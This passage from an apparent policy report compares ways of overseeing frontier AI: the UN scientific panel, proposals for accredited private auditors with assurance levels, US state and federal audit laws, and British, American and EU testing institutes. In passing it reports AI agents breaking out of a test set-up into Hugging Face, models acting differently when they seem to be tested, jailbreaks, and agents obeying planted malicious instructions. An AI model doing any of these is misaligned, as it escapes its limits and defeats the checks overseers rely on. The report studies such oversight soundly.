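The panel concluded only that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones, a modest conclusion that the evidence supports. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. The press release makes a stronger claim, that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". One incident is not much evidence for that, though the panel also drew on wider research.

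### How the findings reach governments

In the same resolution, the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The panel presents its annual report at this meeting.

The first Dialogue was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the preliminary report came out, so delegates had little time to read it. The page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* lists the executive summary in the UN's six official languages but the full report only in English and French. If the point of a UN panel is to reach the countries that others leave out, it should plan for translation from the start.

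The panel's co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views. The General Assembly will hold its informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, where states will exchange views rather than pass resolutions. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

Governments can use the Dialogue to compare laws, share lessons and discuss how to help countries with little computing power, but not to adopt binding rules, send inspectors into a company or stop a model's release. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards, so governments do not have to negotiate a joint text.

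The second Dialogue comes a little closer to a decision. Its co-chairs will consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. The General Assembly has scheduled that review for the session that begins in September 2027, so any formal decision from this process will come more than a year after the panel's first report.

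Governments can act on a finding sooner outside the Dialogue. The panel released its brief as leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly, and on the same day 22 of them called for states to explore a new international institution for AI. Given the timing, the brief is unlikely to have persuaded them, but they could cite it.

### Morse, Trager and Lall's design

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) was written before the General Assembly settled on the panel's form, and aims to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy. It responds to a UN draft from March 2025 that proposed an advisory committee of 40 individuals and an expert committee of 20.

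The proposal was to turn the advisory committee into a council of 40 member states, including the leading AI countries. The council would approve the experts and the final annual report. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the report, and its members could not currently work for industry or government or have other significant ties to either. Four working groups would cover capabilities and risks, AI's effects on society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each group could include up to three people with industry ties, because companies know the most about their own models.

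The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. With all 40 members voting, an amendment would need 27 votes, so no single government could delete a figure it found embarrassing. A state that disagreed but lacked the votes could add a footnote. Morse and colleagues chose the two-thirds rule over the IPCC's consensus rule because an AI report has to come out every year.

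| | IPCC | Morse, Trager and Lall | UN panel as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts? | A bureau that governments elect | A council of 40 states, from the Secretary-General's list | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Can experts have industry ties? | Yes, with disclosure | Only in working groups | Yes, with disclosure |
| Who approves the main text? | All governments, line by line | The council, by two-thirds if necessary | The panel's own members |
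| What can a dissenting state do? | Hold up the wording | Add a footnote | Object after publication |
| How often does a full report appear? | Every several years | Every year | Every year |

The footnote is the best idea in the design. It would let a government record its disagreement without weakening the finding for everybody else. But the council would also need a two-thirds vote, or 27 votes, to approve the whole report, so 14 states could withhold approval. Morse and colleagues do not explain what would happen then. Making the experts' text the default is fairly weak protection if the report still needs those 27 votes.

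Compared with what Morse and colleagues proposed, the General Assembly made the panel's text more independent of governments but its experts less independent of their employers. Their rules would have barred a current manager of a state bank from the expert committee, which would have removed the grounds for Ukraine's objection. The adopted panel also lacks the industry and civil society councils they proposed, which would have met the experts at least three times a year. They thought companies would share more if the meetings were regular.

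The adopted design has no council, but the proposed council need not have delayed a brief on Hugging Face. Under the proposal, working groups could also have published short reports on urgent topics without asking the council first. Governments would have voted on the annual report, which would have made it harder for them to disown but given the scientists less control over it.

### Too broad, too slow or too political?

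The preliminary report covers farming, mental health, elections, jobs, child safety, energy use and many other topics in fewer than 50 pages. A fair criticism is that this leaves little room for the most capable systems. Guterres described the mandate as "intentionally broad", and the breadth has a political purpose, because a government with no AI company may care more about whether a medical chatbot works in its own language than about whether an AI agent can escape from a laboratory.

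Some of these questions are also about safety. The panel reported that machine translation had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A committee that studied only frontier AI could easily miss such an error. The thematic briefs also let the panel's 40 members examine one problem closely, although each brief takes time from their other work. Covering many topics makes the annual report shallower, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for having more countries read it.

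The exclusion of military AI is more damaging. The panel decided that this exclusion also covers the risks of chemical and biological misuse to the extent that they concern the military. A state's use of AI to build chemical or biological weapons would therefore fall outside the panel's work, however strong the evidence.

It is hard to call the panel slow after its quick brief on Hugging Face. The panel saved time by skipping government approval, but its haste led to mistakes. According to the body of the preliminary report, automated laboratories produce more than ten times as much data in materials research, but the executive summary describes a tenfold increase in the speed of discovery, which is a much bigger claim. The summary also drops the words "United States" from a statistic about new jobs. Government delegates reading line by line might well have caught both mistakes.

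A faster panel would still have to wait for evidence, because it relies on what others publish. For the brief, it used disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. If the companies had disclosed nothing, the panel would have had no way to find out what happened.

The American government thinks the UN is seeking power over AI. The panel's members have no such power, but they sometimes come close to giving advice. They wrote that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to build safer systems, and they called a UN-based platform for talks with developers "one promising option". Sceptics will see the second statement as a UN panel recommending more work for the UN. The panel could avoid this criticism by comparing such options without endorsing any of them.

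Others worry about who pays for the panel. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources, and invited states, companies and foundations to contribute more. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that the panel is supported by three high-income governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth. This does not show that the donors influenced a finding, and the panel was critical of concentrated power. But readers need to be able to check the members' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, which the panel could copy cheaply. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, though a standing committee reviews them.

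Governments could also regain influence through the panel's mandate. Its members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel during a review that begins in its 2027–28 session. Although governments cannot change the text of the panel's next report, one that strongly objects to it can try to persuade others to close the panel.

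## The case for private auditors under public supervision

The UN panel could explain the Hugging Face break-in because the companies involved had published accounts of it. Supporters of private auditing don't want to depend on such accounts. They argue that nothing a company publishes can show whether its safeguards work, so outsiders must examine the confidential records and tell everyone else what they found. Private firms and non-profits would do this work once public authorities had judged them fit for it.

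Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The 47 co-authors and contributors include Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, so at least some people see expert reports and audits as complementary. Several others work for organisations that would probably gain work if the plan succeeded, because they test AI models, certify products or underwrite AI risks.

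### Why publication is not enough

Readers of a published test result may not know how hard the testers tried or whether the result holds outside the test. Some of the missing details must stay secret for security reasons, and others make sense only to specialists. Financial auditing offers a solution. An auditor reads a company's bank records and signs a statement about the accounts, so shareholders don't have to read the records themselves.

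Audits could also give developers a commercial reason to invest in safety. A careful developer spends more on safety than a careless one, but both can make the same claims to customers. If audits let buyers tell them apart, the careful developer's spending can help it win sales. This only works for companies that depend on sales. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, a developer that has not made selling products a priority, and they doubt that market pressure would be enough without regulation.

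Brundage and colleagues also argue against leaving audits to governments. Most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary specialists, and to keep up with new models. Governments will also regulate AI and decide its role in national security, so having them conduct the audits as well would concentrate a lot of power. But a purely private market could produce audits that look rigorous and find nothing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to set minimum standards for private auditors, supervise them and punish negligent ones.

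### What the auditors would examine

The auditor would check a company's claims and compare its practices with a standard, which may come from the law, industry practice or the company's own policies.

Auditors would look at four categories of risk:

- Misuse, such as criminals using a model for fraud or a cyberattack.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files or pursuing a goal nobody gave it.
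- Information security, including theft of a model or of users' data.
- Harmful social effects that fit neither of the first two categories, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every case except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that did no serious harm. This is reassuring about harms people have already noticed, but less so about harms that nobody has reported yet. The list also deliberately leaves out slow changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

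According to Brundage and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both regulate frontier developers, omit social risks and only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. An auditor hired to check compliance with those laws would have no reason to examine whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

The auditor should also examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the developer. A company runs many versions of its models, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one. Engineers can make a system riskier without changing the model, for example by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it as an agent, one small step at a time. And a company may secure its public service but leave its research computers exposed. Brundage and colleagues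 call it an "abstraction error" when an auditor treats a part as the whole.

Models that the company uses only internally matter for the same reason. An auditor who examined only released products would not have looked at the test set-up from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A full audit would therefore cover computing hardware and governance as well as models and their software. If a company can't account for how it used its chips, it may have trained a model that the auditor has never seen. Governance records help the auditor decide how far to trust the rest of the evidence. For example, a safety document deserves less trust if its writer was under pressure to approve a launch.

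The audit would start with a contract that sets its scope and the auditor's access. Ideally the auditor would write down the tests, and what would count as passing them, before seeing any results. After gathering evidence, the auditor would show the company a draft so that it could correct factual errors, and would record any remaining objections. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against the company.

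### The four assurance levels

Every audit would state which of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) it had reached, because an auditor who tested a model for three weeks and one who worked inside the company for three years might both report finding no serious problem. The level describes how confident the auditor is in the findings, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

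| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor still trusts | A conclusion it allows | Time and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Several versions of a model, through the kind of interface customers use but with filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company states | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 |
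| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some of the models' inner workings; safety, incident and decision records; samples of logs and training data; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving the auditor | We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its own rules for this release | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, the hardware is genuine and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Several years; several million dollars a year |
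| AAL-4 (very high) | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced visits by separate teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or found a flaw in well-studied cryptography | The company kept to the agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade us | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

Auditors at the lower two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can find mistakes and sloppiness but will probably miss deliberate fraud, which the upper two levels are meant to catch. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, and they count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

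The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year is small compared with the hundreds of millions it takes to develop a leading model, so cost alone is a poor reason to refuse a thorough audit.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that its model weights are safe from theft. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. They don't work through the example of weight security themselves, but applying their levels to it gives roughly the following results.

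AAL-1 suits claims about what a model can do, which an auditor can test from outside. Querying the model, even for weeks, would reveal almost nothing about whether someone could steal it. For a security claim, the auditor would therefore read the company's policy, ask who is responsible for it and look for obvious contradictions. The auditor could conclude that the documents describe sensible protections, but would have to take the company's word that the protections exist.

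At AAL-2, the auditor would spend months comparing the policy with what people do. A security firm working for the auditor could try to break into the systems that store the weights. The auditor could search a sample of access records for former employees who can still log in, and ask engineers how they move weights between data centres. If these checks found no problems, the auditor could conclude that the protections worked in the places it checked. The company might still have a poorly protected copy of the weights elsewhere, such as in a customer's data centre.

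At AAL-3, the auditor could look anywhere. Software would raise an alert when someone copied the weights or loosened an access rule, and the auditor would review exceptions to the security policy as managers granted them. After a year, the auditor could conclude that the protections had stayed in place and that no known copy had left the approved systems. But that conclusion could be wrong if a thief had tampered with the monitoring software or a supplier had hidden a weakness in the chips.

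At AAL-4, the auditors would assume that someone was trying to deceive them. They would use logs that reveal tampering, take apart sample chips to look for hidden changes, and inspect buildings without warning. Employees could earn a reward for reporting a theft. The auditors could then conclude that the protections had held even against a skilled thief with inside help, unless the thief had used a method that no expert had thought of.

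Theft differs from many other safety problems because the company also wants to stop rivals from stealing its main product. Carelessness is therefore usually a bigger worry than deceit, and an AAL-2 audit would find much of the carelessness. Higher levels would matter more if the company wanted to hide a theft that had already happened, or if a foreign government had recruited one of its employees. AAL-2 is much less useful for checking a claim that the company has no secret training runs, because the auditor would be relying on the people with the most reason to lie.

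### Why the upper levels are out of reach

To reach a high-assurance conclusion, auditors need to know that the company has disclosed everything important. This is very hard when a small act can have large consequences, and Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors can partly address the problem by accounting for all of a company's computing power, so that a large hidden training run leaves a gap in the records. But copying a file takes almost no computing power, so this would do little to reveal a theft.

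Inspection also creates a security risk, because every auditor with full access to the weights is another person who could leak them. A company can screen auditors carefully and divide sensitive material among them, but that takes a lot of time and won't work for every company at once.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a more ambitious answer from cryptography, would let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else. They still need too much computing power for practical use at scale. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried another method, using software called PySyft and secure chips to run evaluations in which each side kept its secrets from the other, but so far only with small systems that no customer uses.

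The upper levels also require continuous monitoring. Engineers might install a data diode, a device that lets a small, agreed stream of information out of a data centre but no commands in. Auditors could use it to check that the data centre was still running an approved model and not training a new one. But the tools for this are still at the research stage, and somebody must test whether a determined company could fool them.

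In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon, though they called both dates uncertain. The AAL-4 date looks optimistic for a system they hope could eventually satisfy rival governments.

The proposal has gaps that better technology will not fill. It deals mainly with companies that keep their model weights private, since auditors face different problems once a developer has released the weights publicly. Brundage and colleagues also assume conditions in rich, mostly Western countries, and they single out China as a leading producer of frontier AI where outside assessment lags. They discuss the technical challenges of auditing there but not the political ones, which could easily be harder.

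### Conclusions that expire

A company may change soon after even a thorough audit, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changed in an important way, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level until somebody reviewed it. In the example of the stolen weights, the conclusion might lapse if the company started storing weights in a new data centre.

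How often auditors check something would depend on how quickly it can change. They might examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a large training run or a serious incident would prompt a separate review. Software would monitor the fastest changes, such as an engineer switching off a filter. The company would also have to tell the auditor about planned changes in advance.

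Regulators already use milder versions of the idea that changing a system cancels an auditor's conclusion about it. An aviation company that no longer meets the conditions of its certificate must ask to change the certificate, and companies with information security certificates must keep their controls working. AI developers change their products much more often, so no company would hold a valid conclusion for long if every update cancelled it. But if hardly any updates did, customers would rely on findings about a system that no longer existed. Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding which errors matter, but there is no agreed threshold for how much an AI model must change before an auditor should look again.

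### What California and Illinois have adopted

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq, one of them, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state from January 2029 before they can check whether a company's controls on an AI system comply with California law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audit's subject at the company within the past year. Their reports must describe the audit's limits and say whether the company followed its own safety standards. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

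The companion law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO). To qualify, an auditor must satisfy a state agency that it can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts and manages its conflicts of interest. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending IVOs, for example for misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. The companies that IVOs examine may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

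Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but SB 813 offers a small incentive to do so. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

Earlier versions offered much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records the bill's successive drafts, shows that certification was first a defence against liability for injury or damage. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Legislators eventually dropped that too. They were probably right, because strong legal protection would have encouraged companies to look for the most lenient auditor. But the remaining incentive is weak, especially for a company that expects an audit to find problems, because its opponents in court might use the report against it.

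Newsom sped up the schedule with an executive order on 18 September. The agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. It must also open the register of auditors during 2027, though Mondaq gives both May and December as the deadline. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including whether IVOs should work inside frontier companies and whether the government should verify a "kill switch" for their models.

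Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, and to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law also sets rules for auditors' access, record-keeping and the publication of results. The coalition, an advocacy group that offered advice on the bill's wording, also reports that Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors.

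Illinois has done more than California to ensure that audits happen, because it doesn't let developers decline one. But a yearly audit is much less than the continuous checking that Brundage and colleagues want. An auditor could approve a company's practices in January and not return until the next January, even if engineers changed the system every week.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of federal rules on 4 June 2026 (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the draft adopted Illinois's requirement for independent audits and greatly expanded it. Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

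The bill would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the largest would have the most duties. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own published safety framework.

A company could still promise very little and keep that promise. For companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, the bill would therefore add a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would assess whether the framework was good enough and how the company monitored and reduced risks. It could see unredacted records at any time.

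An IVO could not ban a model. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development or use. Leaving that decision to the Secretary seems wise, since the IVO should face less pressure over its findings than if they triggered a ban automatically. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the fine for breaking the audit rules at up to $1 million per violation per day.

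Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, calls this the most promising federal proposal so far. He likes that Congress would license people to judge the frameworks instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, where they would be hard to change.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the bill defines adequate safety very loosely. A developer would have to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweighed it. Two competent IVOs could weigh the benefits and risks very differently, and one that expected AI to cure many diseases might accept a great deal of risk.

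The thresholds also leave a gap. A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to count as a large developer, so one that spent billions on a powerful model but sold nothing would escape the yearly audit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by what models can do, partly to avoid this problem.

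Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, defends the spending threshold in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, arguing that it keeps the rules from applying to startups. That is a fair reason to exempt small companies but a poor reason to exempt one that has spent billions and has no revenue.

If the bill passed, states could no longer impose their own rules on frontier developers for transparency, audits or incident reports. Illinois's audit requirement is among the intended targets. The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of separate state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. That would spare companies from preparing several versions of the same audit, but would also stop states from trying stricter rules if the federal ones proved weak.

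In September 2026, LegiScan listed the *FRONTIER Act* as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Putting the laws into practice

California passed a law of this kind, SB 53, in 2025. It lets frontier companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose what they do, so that public bodies can check. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the state should carry this out. It warns that officials may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but that harm may occur before they act if they wait for better evidence.

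Singer and colleagues stress some early choices that will shape the system for years: which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Of these, the level of detail matters most to an auditor. If a company promises only to "take security seriously" in its framework, an auditor has nothing to test. If the framework names every tool engineers must use, the company may keep following it after the tools have become useless. A better framework would specify a result, such as preventing outsiders from copying the weights, and how the company will test it.

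Auditors need incident reports too, because a serious incident should prompt them to look again. A state that receives hundreds of reports and reads them in order of arrival could easily miss the one that invalidates an audit. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on SB 53, so other states could copy a poor decision by California.

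They also conclude that California must strengthen its network of evaluators. In Krywko's *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, explains why this will be hard. He thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because only someone with the same expertise can properly check each person's work. Few organisations could supply such a team, and they would compete with AI companies for the same people.

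Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors share specialists and that academic researchers train to do some of the work. They also warn that demanding more audits than good auditors can carry out will encourage corner-cutting, a problem Illinois has until 2028 to avoid.

### Will audits turn into checklists?

A company can satisfy every item on an audit checklist and still be dangerous. An auditor might confirm that employees need two passwords to reach the model's weights but miss a program that copies the weights each night to a server that requires only one. Checklists still suit almost everyone involved in an audit, because the company knows what to prepare, the auditor knows when to stop and the regulator can compare results.

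The danger is greater because, according to Krywko and to Brundage and colleagues, there are no generally accepted, detailed criteria for a rigorous AI audit. Even once such criteria exist, Brundage and colleagues write, companies may concentrate on passing the tests and forget their purpose, and official standards may fall behind because they usually take years to change, while AI can change within months. They concede that even financial auditors, whose rules are much more settled, sometimes follow procedures and miss the larger problem.

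Proponents would fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. For example, the goal of protecting a model's weights from theft would stay the same, while auditors kept inventing new ways to try to steal them. Auditors would choose their own tests and could widen an investigation when they found something suspicious. A supervisory body would inspect the auditors' work and could take away their accreditation.

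The FRONTIER Act contains a similar safeguard. An IVO would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. It would also lose it if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO good reason to look for less obvious problems, but also a reason to fill its reports with warnings in case one turns out to matter.

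Flexible methods would help with problems that a fixed test would miss. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models behave a little differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to, and tend to be more cautious with people who seem to work at AI companies. A model might therefore pass a standard test because it has recognised a tester. An auditor free to change the test could pose as an ordinary customer. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that researchers don't yet know how to solve the problem in general.

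This is a good answer to the objection, but it relies heavily on the auditor's judgement. The freedom that an excellent auditor would use to investigate further could also let a lazy one do less. Brundage and colleagues recognise that loose standards would also let companies shop for a friendly opinion. One remedy they suggest is for a second auditor to repeat the work with the same access, which would expose a careless audit. Repeating the work would roughly double the cost, so supervisors could probably do it only for a sample of audits.

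California may face this problem first. SB 813 directs the state agency to let companies reuse earlier audits where practicable, if those audits meet the new requirements. Mondaq mentions audits under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and SOC 2, a common type of report on a company's data controls. Reusing them would save money, but neither was designed to find out whether a frontier model can help build a weapon or escape from a test. In its criteria, due by May 2027, the agency will need to specify which parts of an old audit still count and which questions need a new one.

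## The case for testing by government institutes

California and Illinois want private firms to examine AI developers, but some tests need knowledge that governments keep secret. To judge whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps amateurs usually fail at, and a sensible government won't give an auditing firm a full list of them. When Britain set up the first state body for testing advanced AI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) claimed that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

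Supporters add that a government institute takes no fees from developers, so it can report a bad result without losing a client. It also answers to ministers and, through them, to a parliament, while a private auditor answers to its clients and perhaps a licensing agency. This is an argument for governments to do the most sensitive tests, not all of them. How well they can do those tests depends on their legal powers, which are weak in Britain and much stronger in the European Union.

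### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, is a directorate of the science department. It is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe and has no say over their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it also cannot compel a company to share a model. Instead, it has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

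The British institute has more money than any similar body. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent. In October 2026 the British government added £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, although it pays less than AI companies.

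Its testers study how far a model could help criminals or weapon-makers, how well its safeguards hold, whether it could escape human control and how it affects society, for example through persuasion. They had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Early access lets developers fix what the testers find before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities this way.

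The institute publishes some of its results. In its first trends report, described in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute said that testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules in general, had risen from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. Over two years, the models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 10% to about half. In December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyberattack test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

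These results are useful to people who follow AI in general, but less useful to someone who wants to know about a particular model. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister refuses to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute tests. If the institute publishes nothing about a model, the public can't tell whether it found no problem, reported one privately or never tested the model.

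The claim about accountability also looks weaker in practice. In September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, then offered a date when members would be away. This may have been bad scheduling, but a parliament can hardly hold testers to account if it doesn't know what they tested and struggles to meet them.

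### The American centre

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The department announced it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. Like the British institute, it began with voluntary agreements and no legal right of access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to let the centre test major models before and after release.

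CAISI concentrates on risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It can call on specialists elsewhere in government, which partly makes up for its small budget. It also examines foreign models for security weaknesses. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

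CAISI needed no permission for that test because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. The finding may well be right, but the Commerce Secretary presented the report as evidence of American dominance in AI, and his department also promotes American exports. Britain has a similar conflict of interest, since the same budget gave £120 million to its institute and £140 million to a unit that invests in British AI companies.

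### Europe's right to demand access

The European Union relies less on companies' goodwill. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate general-purpose models itself. The Office can do this when a company's documents don't settle whether a model complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the company's usual interface or other technical means. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

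A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order the company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the Office. Its members must be independent of AI developers, a stricter rule than the UN panel's. If the experts suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level, they can send the Office a "qualified alert", which gives it a reason to open an evaluation but does not oblige it to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. Neither the UN panel nor Bengio's team can prompt an inspection in these ways.

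The Office does not have to test every model, because developers have their own duties. Many follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their most capable models and to have qualified outsiders evaluate them too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search properly and find nobody qualified. Because there are so few good evaluators, companies could use the second exception often. Meta declined to sign the code, but it must still comply with the Act.

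The European system has gaps too. Developers do not need the Office's approval before releasing a model, so the Office may evaluate it only after the public has started using it. The Act applies mainly to models placed on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratories may fall outside it. The Office has had its powers for only four months, and it is too early to know how readily it will use them.

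### What the institutes learn from each other

Governments with such institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* says the mandate also shifted towards the science of testing. Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Its members include the United States but not China.

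The network's largest joint test, published in July 2025, examined AI agents. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists eight countries and the European Commission as participants, but not the United States. The main aim was to learn how to test agents, and the participants kept the models' names secret.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked as agents on about 1,500 tasks, with about 1,200 simulated tools. Participants translated the tasks to test the agents in nine languages, including Hindi, Korean and Kiswahili. Two other models then judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked those judgments.

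The agents passed only about 40% of the tasks in English. Even in their best languages, one model passed about 57% and the other about 35%. Pass rates had reached about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested ordinary conversations. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the size of the drop means little, but the drop suggests that a model that behaves well in a chat may behave much worse when it can take actions.

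The model judges were also unreliable. One disagreed with the human reviewers in 23% of cases and the other in 28%, and they were too lenient in most languages. An institute that used a model as a judge to save money could therefore approve agents that a person would have failed.

Britain led the part on cyberattacks. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models with public weights on two public sets of hacking problems, then changed one setting at a time. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could use led to almost no extra successes. The models ran into faults in the testing software on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

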